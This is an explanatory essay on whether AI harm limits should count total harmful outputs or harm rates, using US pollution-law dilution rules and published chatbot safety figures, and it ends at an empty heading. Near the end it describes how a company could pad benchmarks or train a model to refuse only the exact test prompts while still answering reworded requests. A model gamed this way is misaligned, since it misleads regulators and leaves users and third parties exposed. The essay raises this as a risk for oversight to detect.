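# Should limits on AI harm count total harmful outputs or the harm rate?

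## Harm rates, harm totals and why the choice matters

A regulator, or an AI company setting its own rules, can limit harm as a rate, such as harmful responses per thousand conversations, or as a total, such as harmful responses per day. The rate can fall while the total rises. Suppose a chatbot service handles 1 million conversations a day and 1 in 1,000 contains a harmful response, which makes 1,000 harmful responses a day. Over the next year, the company improves its safeguards and halves the rate to 1 in 2,000, but traffic triples to 3 million conversations a day. The service now produces 1,500 harmful responses a day. It now meets a limit of 1 in 1,500 conversations, which it previously exceeded, but exceeds a limit of 1,200 harmful responses a day, which it previously met.

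### Rates, totals and exposure

A harmful output is a response or action by an AI system that meets a stated definition of harm, such as usable help with a crime or encouragement of self-harm. The number of harmful outputs depends heavily on that definition. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) gave two openly available models the same 90 safety-test prompts, 100 times each, and counted failures under narrower and wider definitions. When only harmful text counted as a failure, Google's Gemma-3N-E4B failed 5,361 times per 100,000 queries and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B failed 1,262 times. When gibberish and failures to refuse also counted, the figures rose to 19,504 and 7,821. Most of the increase for GPT-OSS came from gibberish, which few people would count as harm.

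The harm rate is the number of harmful outputs divided by a stated measure of use, such as conversations, messages or users. The harm total is the number of harmful outputs in a stated period, whatever the amount of use. One identity connects them:

harm total = harm rate × use

The rate and the measure of use must have matching units, so a rate per conversation is multiplied by the number of conversations and a rate per user by the number of users. The result equals the total by definition for a past period, but it is a forecast when applied to a future one. Broadwater multiplies query volume by the measured probability of failure to get an expected number of failures, and offers the result as a first approximation that assumes independent queries under fixed conditions. Independence mainly affects how much the actual count may differ from the expected one. The larger assumption is that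 real queries resemble the tested ones. Broadwater drew the prompts from a benchmark of safety-relevant requests, so the figure of 5,361 failures per 100,000 queries should not be used as a forecast for ordinary traffic.

AI safety is usually measured by rates from tests like these. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of passes and failures. Because these proportions are based on test cases, Yu and colleagues estimate frequency in real use by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by those requests' share of real traffic. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those for hateful content. Despite these similar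 scores, the estimated frequencies of unrefused requests in real use are about 1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hateful content.

Exposure is the number of occasions on which a given harm could occur, for example conversations in which a user mentions suicide. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as "the opportunity for harm to occur" and estimates it separately from the total. Exposure is often a small part of use, so the harm rate can fall without anyone being safer. Suppose that 10,000 of the invented service's first million daily conversations mention suicide, and that the chatbot responds harmfully in 1,000 of them. The company then launches a homework helper without changing its safeguards, which adds another million conversations a day, none of them risky. The harm rate across all conversations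 halves through dilution, because the added use is harmless. The total stays at 1,000, and a user who mentions suicide still has a one-in-ten chance of a harmful response. Better safeguards would have lowered that chance.

Harm per exposure is therefore harder to dilute than harm per conversation, but it can still fall while total harm rises. Mengesha and colleagues call a harm "mitigating" when exposure grows and harm per exposure falls. They apply this label to chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm in the United States for 2024 and 2025, although they estimate that the number of harmful conversations rose about 1.7-fold. They warn that the label does not indicate the absolute scale of harm and that readers should always consider it alongside the underlying estimates.

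### What a threshold is for

A threshold is a value set in advance that has a consequence when crossed. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked 166 experts about thresholds and found general agreement that different ones should serve different purposes. A threshold for harmful outputs could determine whether a company may release a model, or it could trigger a report, penalty or restriction.

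A release decision comes before the public has used the model, so there are no harmful outputs to count, and companies mostly look at what the model can do. In its *Preparedness Framework*, for example, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. For its Astra model, OpenAI also introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation before broader internal deployment, to test whether the model behaves as intended. A capability threshold doesn't measure either the rate or the total of harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, treat capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk thresholds, which directly limit the likelihood and severity of harm. They recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds for now, because estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable.

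Older industries set risk thresholds both as rates and as totals over time. Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation standard, a rate limit under which a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. If airlines fly twice as many hours, the expected number of such failures doubles and every aircraft still complies. Safety engineers also plot accidents by the number of people killed and by how often per year an accident at least that deadly occurs. A limit drawn on such a chart caps the number of these accidents expected per year, regardless of flight-hours or any other measure of use.

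Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, measure AI misuse by expected harm per year, which is the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the harm done by a success. Calculating this before a model's release requires a forecast of its use. They also adjust the estimate by a factor that depends on how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the company's own interface and less than 1 for restricted access. It can be more than 1 for freely downloadable models, since users can copy them and remove their safeguards.

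A threshold for reporting can rest on what has already happened. Most of the experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed agreed that a company should disclose a breach publicly and inform key stakeholders, but they did not agree on what else it should do. Existing law mostly works incident by incident. The European Union's AI Act obliges some companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has a mandate to consolidate the reports. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two laws on the most advanced AI models, define catastrophic risk by amount rather than by rate: over 50 people killed or badly hurt, or damage above $1 billion. Anterola and colleagues note that SB 53 counts property damage from a single incident, not over a year, so 20,000 separate frauds of $100,000 each would not meet the $1 billion threshold even though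 they would total $2 billion.

Penalties and restrictions need the most reliable numbers, because the company has a financial stake in the result. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) allows that some thresholds should lead to stronger risk management rather than an immediate halt. But any consequence a company wants to avoid gives it a reason to find the easiest way to get under the limit. Koessler and colleagues worry that risk thresholds may encourage artificially low estimates. Under a rate-based limit, a company has an easier option, because it can comply by expanding harmless uses while reporting every figure honestly.

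A regulator could use different measures for different purposes. It could approve models for release based on their harm rate, require public reports of yearly harm totals, and base fines on either measure.

### Who bears the harm

In misuse, a person uses an AI system to harm somebody else, usually a third party such as the target of a fraud or a sexual deepfake, who may never have used the system. A system can also harm its own user, for example by encouraging a suicidal person or giving a patient bad medical advice. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Generative AI companies must publish transparency reports*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make much the same distinction, and add harmful content that nobody requested. A chatbot that falsely accuses a professor of sexual harassment harms a third party even if the user had no ill intent.

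Which number is relevant depends on who is harmed. Someone deciding whether to use a chatbot wants to know their own chance of coming to harm, so they can weigh it against the expected benefit. A rate per user helps with that decision, and a rate per exposure helps more if the person knows they are at risk. A third party who is defrauded made no such choice, and another million homework conversations would lower the harm rate without helping that victim or reducing the number of people defrauded. The case for totals is therefore strongest when the harm falls on third parties. Totals also matter when users are harmed, because a health service planning its crisis lines needs to know how many people will call, whatever share of chatbot users they represent.

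### The proposal

The argument for totals is that limits and reports should both give the number of harmful outputs in a fixed period, so that growth in harmless use cannot bring a system into compliance. Under a rate-based limit, a company above the line can get below it by preventing harmful outputs or by adding harmless conversations, but only prevention helps victims. The rate can fall through added conversations even if the company acts in good faith, because a popular product attracts new users, and most of them may want help with harmless tasks such as spreadsheets. Under a total-based limit, the extra conversations don't help the company comply, because they don't change the count. United States pollution law has rules with the same purpose, which stop a factory from meeting a concentration limit by adding clean water.

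Companies would still measure harm rates, which they need to compare models. A person could also accept only half of the proposal, supporting reports in totals but opposing limits on them, because publishing a total doesn't commit anyone to a view about how high it should be allowed to be.

Two published proposals partly resemble this one. Narayanan and Kapoor want companies to report how often each category of harmful output occurred in the reporting period. They argue that this is feasible because a company would need to analyse only a small sample of conversations. Either a rate or a count would meet their demand. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) borrows directly from pollution policy, but it proposes a yearly cap on the computation that companies use to serve consumers. It aims to improve efficiency and does not address harmful outputs, though its distinction between caps and credit schemes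 applies to them too. Credit schemes give each company a baseline but set no overall cap, so total emissions can still rise as an economy grows.

Social media companies faced this choice earlier. In *Hard Questions* (2018), Facebook called impact its most important measure and expressed it as views of violating content multiplied by the impact of each view, which is a total weighted by severity. Meta, Facebook's parent company, has since put prevalence first, meaning the percentage of views that contain such content. According to the Online Hate Prevention Institute's *Is Meta underreporting hate speech?*, a Meta policy director told an Australian royal commission that prevalence was the most important metric and that hate speech remained low by that measure. Andre Oboler, the institute's chief executive, objected that a tiny percentage makes a vast amount of hate speech look insignificant.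 He calculated that hateful material receives about 577,000 views a year for every 100,000 Australian Facebook users, or nearly six per user.

Oboler's alternative is still a rate, but it divides by people instead of views, which Meta uses. It would not fall if existing users scrolled through more harmless posts, but it would fall if many people who see no hate speech joined. Only a full count would be unaffected by either change. Platformer, a technology newsletter, converted a rate into a total for ChatGPT, calculating that the 0.15 percent of weekly users who express suicidal intent amount to 1.2 million people. That total measures exposure rather than harmful outputs.

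The main reply is that use brings benefits as well as harm, and that nearly all attempts to stop bad uses of AI also hinder good ones, as *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) argues. A limit on the total also penalises size. A company with a hundred times as many conversations as its rival and a tenth of the harm rate would still produce ten times as many harmful outputs.

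## How pollution law stops compliance by dilution

United States pollution law has dealt with dilution since the 1980s and has two remedies for it. A regulator can keep a concentration limit and forbid companies from meeting it by adding water or other clean material, or it can limit the mass of the pollutant, which adding water does not reduce. Only the limit on mass resembles a limit on total harmful outputs.

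### One factory under both remedies

Suppose a factory produces 100 grams of a toxic metal a day in 10,000 litres of waste water, a concentration of 10 milligrams per litre, and the legal limit is 2 milligrams per litre. The factory could meet the limit by installing equipment that removes 80 of the 100 grams. It could also meet the limit by adding 40,000 litres of clean water, but all 100 grams would still leave the factory every day.

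A ban on dilution stops the factory from meeting the limit by adding tap water, so it has to remove the 80 grams. A mass limit of 20 grams a day, which is what the original 10,000 litres would carry at 2 milligrams per litre, has the same effect here. However much water the factory adds, it will exceed the mass limit fivefold until it treats the waste.

The two remedies have different effects when the factory grows. If it doubles production, it will have 200 grams of metal in 20,000 litres of waste water each day. Treating that water to 2 milligrams per litre leaves 40 grams, twice what the factory discharged when it treated the smaller flow. The factory meets the concentration limit without diluting anything, but it exceeds the mass limit unless the regulator raises that limit. A ban on dilution stops companies from meeting a concentration limit by adding water, but it doesn't limit the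 total they discharge.

### The ban for hazardous waste

In 1984, Congress prohibited the disposal of untreated hazardous waste on land and told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set treatment standards. As EPA explains in *Land Disposal Restrictions for Hazardous Waste*, these standards specify either concentration levels or treatment methods. Before sending waste to a landfill, a company must determine whether it is hazardous and, if so, meet the standard for that type of waste.

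A company could meet a concentration limit by mixing its waste with something harmless. A federal regulation, 40 CFR 268.3, forbids this. According to the text on FindLaw, nobody who produces, transports, handles, treats, stores or disposes of restricted waste may dilute it "as a substitute for adequate treatment". A company may still combine wastes that need the same treatment and treat them together, even though this dilutes each one. EPA considers a treatment ineffective if it doesn't destroy, remove or permanently immobilise the hazardous substances.

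Treatment can be hard to tell from dilution. *LDR* (Franson, 2022), a presentation for Connecticut's environmental regulator, describes a case from July 2019. Clean Harbors of Connecticut, a waste company, mixed about 500 pounds of solids containing lead and chromium with 2,000 pounds of non-hazardous waste and about 2,500 pounds of cement and other treatment chemicals. Before the test results arrived, it moved the mixture into a container that already held about 30,000 pounds of non-hazardous solids. The results showed that the treatment had failed. The company then treated the whole load again, failed the test for lead again, and passed on the third attempt.

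By then, the original 500 pounds made up about 1% of the load, because the company had mixed them with 45,800 pounds of other material. The final test could not separate the chemicals' effect from that of the extra solids. The company argued that the mixing was not dilution because it was not intentional. Franson concluded that it was prohibited dilution, and advised regulators to write prescriptive permit conditions "to avoid debate".

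Section 268.3(d) bans a less obvious practice, adding iron filings to waste that contains lead. A brass foundry in Nacogdoches, Texas, added iron dust and filings to its contaminated sand. The sand then passed the standard laboratory test, which measures how much lead leaches into a liquid, and went to the town landfill as ordinary waste. EPA's *Land Disposal Restrictions--Phase IV* (1997) describes two studies of samples from the foundry and the landfill. Douglas Kendall, an EPA chemist, found that iron lowers the amount of dissolved lead during the test but oxidises in a landfill and stops working. Monitoring at landfills confirmed that lead was leaching out. Three outside reviewers agreed that adding iron was not treatment.

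The iron worked mainly by reacting chemically during the test, and only slightly by adding bulk. EPA still classes the practice as impermissible dilution, because it improves the test result while the lead can still escape.

### Sewers, mixed waste water and mass limits

The second ban applies to factories that discharge into public sewers. EPA sets standards for particular industries, and its *National pretreatment standards* allow for limits on concentration, mass, or mass per unit of production. Adding water helps a factory meet only a concentration limit. Under 40 CFR 403.6(d), a factory may not use extra water or other dilution in place of adequate treatment. The same paragraph provides the second remedy. The local or state authority that supervises the discharge may, but need not, impose mass limits on factories that dilute and in other cases where mass limits are appropriate.

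Some factories want a mass limit because a concentration limit penalises them for saving water. If the factory in the example removes 80 grams of metal and then halves its water use, the remaining 20 grams will be in 5,000 litres, at twice the permitted concentration. A factory that conserves water can therefore ask for an equivalent mass limit, which the authority calculates by multiplying the factory's average daily flow by the concentration standard. For 10,000 litres a day at 2 milligrams per litre, the limit is 20 grams a day.

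To qualify, the factory must not have used dilution as a substitute for treatment. Without this condition, the authority might calculate the mass limit from the diluted flow of 50,000 litres, and the resulting limit of 100 grams would legalise the original discharge. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by calculating a permitted total from a harm rate and an inflated measure of use.

An equivalent mass limit can also change, because it caps total discharge for a given level of production. The factory must tell the authority if it expects production to vary by more than 20% from the baseline, and the authority must then reassess the limit. If production doubled, the authority could raise the limit from 20 grams to 40.

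Factories also mix waste water for ordinary engineering reasons, for example when cooling water joins process water on the way to a treatment plant. Section 403.6(e) deals with this through the combined wastestream formula, which lowers the concentration limit to offset the dilution. For a single regulated stream, it works out as:

adjusted limit = ordinary limit × (total flow − diluting flow) ÷ total flow

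If the extra 40,000 litres in the example are cooling water, the adjusted limit is 2 × (50,000 − 40,000) ÷ 50,000, or 0.4 milligrams per litre. At that concentration, 50,000 litres carry 20 grams of metal, the same as before mixing. For several regulated streams, the formula uses the average of their limits, weighted by flow.

The result depends on how the authority classifies the added water. Diluting flow includes storm water, cooling water that touches nothing in the process, and process water that EPA could exempt because the pollutant is undetectable in it. Other unregulated process water counts towards the total flow but not the diluting flow. If the 40,000 litres were unregulated process water of this kind, the limit would stay at 2 milligrams per litre and the factory could discharge all 100 grams. If a stream that normally counts as diluting contains a significant amount of the pollutant,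 the authority can decide which category applies. The factory can avoid the formula by testing its process water before mixing, when the ordinary limit applies.

### Permits for rivers and other waters

Mass is the normal unit for factories and sewage works that discharge directly into rivers, lakes or the sea. They need a permit under a national system known as NPDES, and eCFR's *Calculating NPDES permit conditions* contains the relevant rule, 40 CFR 122.45(f). Permits must express limits on pollutants in terms of mass, with three exceptions:

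- The first covers properties such as acidity, temperature and radiation, which have no meaningful mass.
- The second applies when the underlying standard uses another unit. This could cover many permits, since national standards often use concentrations.
- The third applies to some limits that officials set case by case, if they cannot relate the mass of the pollutant to any measure of the plant's operation. The regulation gives the example of suspended solids from certain mines. In these cases, the permit has to ensure that dilution does not replace treatment.

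Under the third exception, the law relies on a ban on dilution instead of a mass limit where a mass limit is infeasible. A permit can also set both a mass limit and a concentration limit, and the discharger must then comply with both.

These mass limits can also rise with production. When officials base a limit on production, they must use a reasonable measure of the factory's actual production, not its maximum capacity, and they may include a higher limit for an expected increase. Other parts of American water law set a total pollution limit for a whole body of water and divide it among dischargers, but the rule on units does not do so by itself.

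### When dilution counts as treatment

Dilution sometimes removes the danger. Hazardous waste law distinguishes listed wastes, which EPA has named in its regulations, from characteristic wastes, which are hazardous because they are ignitable, corrosive, reactive or toxic. In 1990, EPA decided that companies could dilute most ignitable, corrosive and reactive wastes until they lost that property. It reasoned that "it should not matter how the characteristic property is removed". Environmental groups and an association of waste-treatment companies challenged the decision in a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, which ruled in *Chemical Waste Management, Inc. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1992).

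The court held that the statute sets a goal for treatment, which is to minimise short-term and long-term threats to health and the environment, and allows any method that achieves this goal. The waste has to lose its hazardous property, and any toxic substances in it must no longer threaten people or the environment. The court rejected the environmental groups' argument that dilution can never qualify because treatment always requires some technology.

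Corrosive waste came closest to passing this test. Enough water will stop an acid from being corrosive, and the court accepted dilution as treatment if no toxic substances remained at dangerous levels. But EPA had given conflicting accounts of whether corrosive wastes contain such substances. The lawyer Barry Needleman (1994) recounts in *Chemical Waste Management, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* that the court overturned that part of the rule but left EPA free to supply the evidence.

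EPA's case for diluting ignitable waste failed more clearly. EPA conceded that some of this waste contains toxic substances that survive dilution, and it had warned that mixing could release harmful vapours and that the waste might become ignitable again. For most reactive wastes, the court saw no evidence that toxic substances would remain, but it objected that diluting the waste could set off a violent reaction. The court required EPA to limit companies to safe methods or show that the risk was insignificant.

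Toxic metals are the clearest case against dilution. In a footnote, the court gave the example of 1,000 litres of waste containing 3 milligrams of cadmium per litre. The threshold for hazardous waste and the treatment standard are both 1 milligram per litre. Treatment would remove at least 2,000 milligrams of cadmium. Adding 2,000 litres of water would also meet the standard, but all 3,000 milligrams would remain. The court wrote that dilution "does not prevent any of the metals from entering the environment". It made a similar point about listed wastes, which generally contain a substance, such as arsenic, that may accumulate again after dilution.

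The court also allowed dilution as a step towards treatment. Plants regulated under the Clean Water Act often combine waste from several sources and hold it in lagoons. The court let them continue, provided that they eventually removed as much of the toxic substances as separate treatment would have. It did not allow the same for deep injection wells, because waste is not treated once it is underground. Companies could dilute waste before injecting it only if dilution alone met the full standard, or if they could show that the waste would not migrate from the well.

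Congress reversed part of the ruling in 1996. EPA had written stricter standards for waste water in these plants and wells to comply with the ruling, but its *Land Disposal Restrictions Phase III* (1996) called the risks "very small" compared with other environmental problems and backed a bill to remove the requirement. Clinton's *Statement on Signing the Land Disposal Program Flexibility Act of 1996* (1996) also described the wastes as low-risk and already regulated under other laws. EPA published its new standards and withdrew them on the same day.

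The *Land Disposal Program Flexibility Act of 1996* exempts waste from the land disposal restrictions if it is hazardous only because of a characteristic and loses that characteristic before it reaches a lagoon or other land-based unit. The waste must pass through a treatment system regulated under the Clean Water Act, or an equivalent one. A similar exemption covers waste that has lost the characteristic by the time a company injects it into certain regulated wells. EPA's second notice titled *Land Disposal Restrictions Phase III* (1996) confirmed that a company can remove the characteristic "by any means, including dilution", so even the cadmium waste in the court's footnote could qualify.

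The exemption for water-treatment systems is now in section 268.3(b). It does not cover reactive cyanide waste or waste for which EPA requires a particular treatment method, and the Act does not exempt listed wastes. Outside the exempt systems, companies must still treat the toxic substances in characteristic waste before disposing of it on land. Congress also told EPA to study the remaining risks within five years and gave it the power to add requirements. Diluting cadmium doesn't remove any of it, so the exemption reflects a judgement about which risks deserved more regulation.

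### Where the analogy with AI holds and fails

Adding harmless outputs leaves the harmful ones unchanged, just as diluting waste leaves the same amount of cadmium in it. Acids are different because dilution makes them less dangerous. The case against accepting dilution is arguably stronger for AI than for metals. EPA has proposed concentrations below which it would no longer consider certain wastes hazardous, but a low harm rate does not reduce the harm to a fraud victim.

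The analogy is weaker here because the harmless material is there for a different reason. The factory adds water to pass a test, whereas harmless conversations are the product that an AI company sells, and they would take place even if there were no limit. A Senate committee report that the D.C. Circuit quoted would count only dilution "which occurs as a normal part of the process" when establishing concentrations. By that standard, growth in homework help is legitimate, and a ban modelled on section 268.3 would not stop that growth from bringing a company into compliance. To prevent that, a regulator needs to limit total harmful outputs or correct the rate for the added use.

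The mass rules support a total-based limit, but not necessarily a fixed one, because regulators can raise a factory's limit when its production grows. An AI company could ask for the same treatment as its traffic grows. However, only production that creates the pollutant justifies a higher limit for a factory. Similarly, more conversations about suicide might justify a higher limit on harmful responses to them if the chance of a harmful response can't be lowered further, but more conversations about spreadsheets would not justify raising that limit.

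The combined wastestream formula could be adapted to AI to make this distinction. The service in the earlier example has 1 million daily conversations and 1,000 harmful outputs, so it would exceed a limit of 1 in 2,000 conversations, which allows 500. Adding a million harmless homework conversations would bring it into compliance, because 1,000 in 2 million is 1 in 2,000. Under the formula it would still fail, because the limit would drop to 1 in 4,000, which again allows only 500 harmful outputs. As with factories, the difficulty is classification. A regulator would have to treat homework help as the equivalent of cooling water, although a student using it might mention suicide. Testing before mixing is simpler, and for AI that means measuring harm per exposure.

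Under eCFR rule 122.45(g), a factory can get credit for pollutants already in the water it takes in, up to the incoming amount. It generally has to draw that water from the same river or lake into which it discharges. The credit makes sense because the factory is returning pollution that was already there. AI companies might similarly object that they do not control what users ask for. But a model that gives a criminal the missing steps of a plan has added something that was not in the request, so a rise in malicious requests can explain a higher harm total without justifying a similar credit.

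An AI company could do something much like deliberate dilution by padding a safety test with easy cases. If its model fails 50 of 1,000 difficult prompts, the failure rate is 5%. Adding 4,000 prompts that the model always handles safely lowers the rate to 1%, with the same 50 failures. This would work on any benchmark that reports only the overall proportion of failures.

A company could also pad the denominator when it measures real use. It might count each message instead of each conversation, or treat every step an AI agent takes as a separate use. It might combine a companion app, where many users are vulnerable, with office software and publish one rate for both. These choices can all have innocent explanations, so a ban that depended on the company's purpose would lead to the same argument as in Connecticut. Franson's advice to write prescriptive conditions would help here too. A regulator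 could specify the test set, the unit of use and the products that each rate covers. It could also require approval for changes, as eCFR rule 403.6(e) does when a factory wants to test its waste water at a different point.

A limit on total harmful outputs would make it pointless to add harmless ones to lower the rate, but a company could still game the test itself, as with the iron filings in the foundry case. It could train a model to refuse the exact prompts in a safety test while still answering the same requests in different words. Both the number and the rate of failures on the test would fall, but the model would be just as harmful in use. Scientists in the foundry case took samples from the landfill as well as the factory, and an AI regulator would similarly need to sample real conversations.

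## How an AI harm rate can fall while harmful outputs rise

Most AI safety tests produce a percentage, which doesn't depend on how many people use the model. If ten times as many people start using a service for the same sorts of things, it will produce about ten times as many harmful outputs, but its test score will stay the same.

### Pass marks and grades

China sets percentage pass marks for generative AI in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. The standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, lists 31 types of risk, from incitement to subvert the state to age discrimination and invasions of privacy. At least 90% of a model's test answers must contain none of them. Testers pick at least 1,000 questions at random from a larger bank and check the answers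 by hand, then run a check of the same size with software. In a further test, the model must refuse at least 95% of a set of 300 or more questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set of 300 or more that it should answer.

The same pass marks appeared a year earlier in TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a document from China's national committee on cybersecurity standards. Under either document, a service passes with 100 bad answers out of 1,000, whether it has a thousand users or a hundred million. The 2025 standard does require the number of people monitoring a service to suit its scale. The 2024 document also contains a daily count, but it applies to what users type rather than what the company's model produces. Companies should take measures such as suspending service when a user enters illegal or unhealthy material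 five times in one day.

MLCommons, an industry consortium, grades chatbots from "Poor" to "Excellent" with its AILuminate benchmark, which covers 12 categories of hazard. A model earns "Excellent" if fewer than 0.1% of its responses violate the benchmark's rules, which means fewer than 12 violations on the official test's 12,000 private prompts. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* explains that the other grades compare a model with a reference built from two of the safest small models that anyone can download. "Good" means between half and one and a half times as many violating responses as the reference, and "Poor" means more than three times as many. A model could lose a grade if MLCommons adopted a safer reference, but not because a hundred million more people started using the model.

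Companies use the same kind of score in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which refers readers to an addendum to the GPT-5 system card, reports a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. An updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, behaved as OpenAI wanted in 91% of them, up from 77% for the previous version.

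Harmless new users can't raise a score on a fixed set of prompts, so the increase from 77% to 91% is evidence that the model itself improved. It is much weaker evidence about how often the model fails in real use, because OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong and warns that the error rates do not represent normal traffic. The size of an improvement can also differ between tests and real use. On a similar test about psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms, the score rose from 27% to 92%, so failures fell by 89%. OpenAI estimated that the update reduced failures in challenging conversations of this kind by 65% in real traffic.

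### OpenAI's figures for users in distress

In its October 2025 post, OpenAI also estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The message figure is a third of the user figure, even though its definition is wider and includes implicit signs and thoughts without a plan. A user who sends 50 messages in a week and expresses explicit suicidal intent in one of them counts fully towards the user figure, but the other 49 messages lower the message figure.

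The post does not convert these percentages into numbers of people. Platformer's figure of 1.2 million people a week is based on the roughly 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* gives the same figure, and puts the 0.07% of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania at 560,000 people. Adding the two numbers would double-count people who show both kinds of signs.

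These totals only measure exposure. Many of the users may have received a good response, and some may have been safer as a result. Calculating a harm total would also require knowing how often ChatGPT responded badly, but OpenAI published only the change. It estimated that its safeguards and the updated model had achieved a 65% reduction in the rate of responses that did not fully comply with its policy on self-harm and suicide. That could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. A response can also fail to comply fully without being harmful, for example if it is kind and sensible but omits something OpenAI wanted the model to mention.

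A 65% reduction leaves 35% of the original rate, so growth would cancel it once ChatGPT conversations about suicide and self-harm reached about 2.9 times their earlier number (1 ÷ 0.35). For conversations involving emotional reliance on the chatbot, OpenAI reported a reduction of about 80%, which a fivefold increase in those conversations would cancel.

Growth of that size is possible within a year. Mengesha and colleagues cite 300 million weekly ChatGPT users in January 2025 and about 850 million in December, 2.8 times as many. But growth was slower after the update. According to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, about an eighth more than in October. If conversations about suicide grew in proportion, there would still have been about 60% fewer non-compliant responses than before the improvements,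 so the total probably fell along with the rate in those months.

The February update gives no newer figures for how many users show signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI has since disclosed that it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, and regular reports are due to begin in early 2027 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Rijo points out that OpenAI gave no baseline. The number could rise because more users make threats, because OpenAI detects more threats, or because it lowers its threshold for making a referral. Even with a baseline, the number would be a poor measure of harmful outputs because it counts the company's own actions.

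Any count of responses would miss some failures. ChatGPT could give a suicidal teenager an excellent reply while the system that should notify a parent does nothing. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers the failure to notify parents, as well as OpenAI's first report on teenagers' use of its products.

### An estimate for the United States

Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate the missing total for all chatbots used in the United States. They wanted to know how many conversations a year involve a user seeking support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of these the chatbot encourages the user or fails to discourage them. News reports gave them almost nothing to work with. Once they had removed duplicates and general articles from the OECD's database of AI incidents, they had one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025.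 They therefore built their estimate from the number of users, in four steps:

1. They collected figures for ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide, which rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025.
2. They assumed that 18% of these users were American, and used ChatGPT's share of web traffic to add the users of other chatbots. This gave about 34 million weekly users in the United States at the start of the period and 243 million at the end.
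3. They assumed that 0.15% of users had a relevant conversation each week, which made about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
4. They estimated the share of poor responses from OpenAI's published test results: 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October to December.

This works out to about 2.4 million conversations with poor responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, a rise of about 1.7-fold. The total rose because the number of relevant conversations tripled, while the share with a poor response fell by only about 45%, from 60% to 33%.

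Mengesha and colleagues sort such cases into four categories, according to whether exposure and harm per exposure are rising or falling.

| Category | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising | Urgent attention |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling | Close monitoring |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising | Protection for the people still at risk |
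| Receding | Falling | Falling | Continue the current approach |

The table does not show the total. Chatbot conversations about self-harm would still have counted as "Mitigating" if the total had risen much further, as long as exposure rose faster.

The label is uncertain. Mengesha and colleagues allowed each harm estimate to be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. A simulation with these margins gave "Mitigating" a weight of 58.6% and "Escalating" 9.8%, and left 31.6% unclassifiable. With the same margins, the number of poor responses could have been from 1.2 to 4.8 million in 2024 and from 2 to 8 million in 2025. These ranges overlap, so the rise in the total is also uncertain.

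The largest problem is the fourth step, which takes its shares of poor responses from difficult conversations that OpenAI chose because its models were likely to fail in them. It is hard to believe that chatbots responded badly to 60% of ordinary users who sought support, and 4 million shouldn't be quoted as a count of dangerous responses. If the true shares were a tenth as high in both years, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000. That would still be a 1.7-fold rise, because an error of the same proportion in both years doesn't affect the trend.

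But the error may have changed over time. In the estimate, the share of poor responses falls from 60% to 8%, a reduction of 87%. Clinicians who compared the updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o, an older model, for OpenAI found that GPT-5 gave only 52% fewer undesired answers in difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. Whether the total rose or fell between the start of 2024 and the end of 2025 depends on which reduction is used. In January 2024, 34 million weekly users would have had about 31,000 conversations with poor responses a week. In December 2025, 243 million users would have had about 29,000 with an 87% reduction, or about 105,000 with a 52% reduction.

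A yearly total can hide a rise and fall within the year. If the number of users grew steadily through 2025, the estimate implies that conversations with poor responses peaked at roughly 150,000 a week in July, then fell steeply when the new models arrived. Most of the poor responses in the 2025 total would then have come from the first seven months. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a single period. Under a limit on total harm, a company could therefore exceed its limit for the year even though its most recent months were its best.

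The third step is weak because it assumes that exposure grew as fast as use. OpenAI published the 0.15% figure once, in October 2025, and Mengesha and colleagues applied it to every month of both years and to every company's users. If the people who joined in 2025 were less likely to discuss suicide than earlier users, exposure grew less than threefold. If it had grown less than about 1.8-fold, the 45% improvement would have reduced the total.

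### Low rates in Anthropic's conversations

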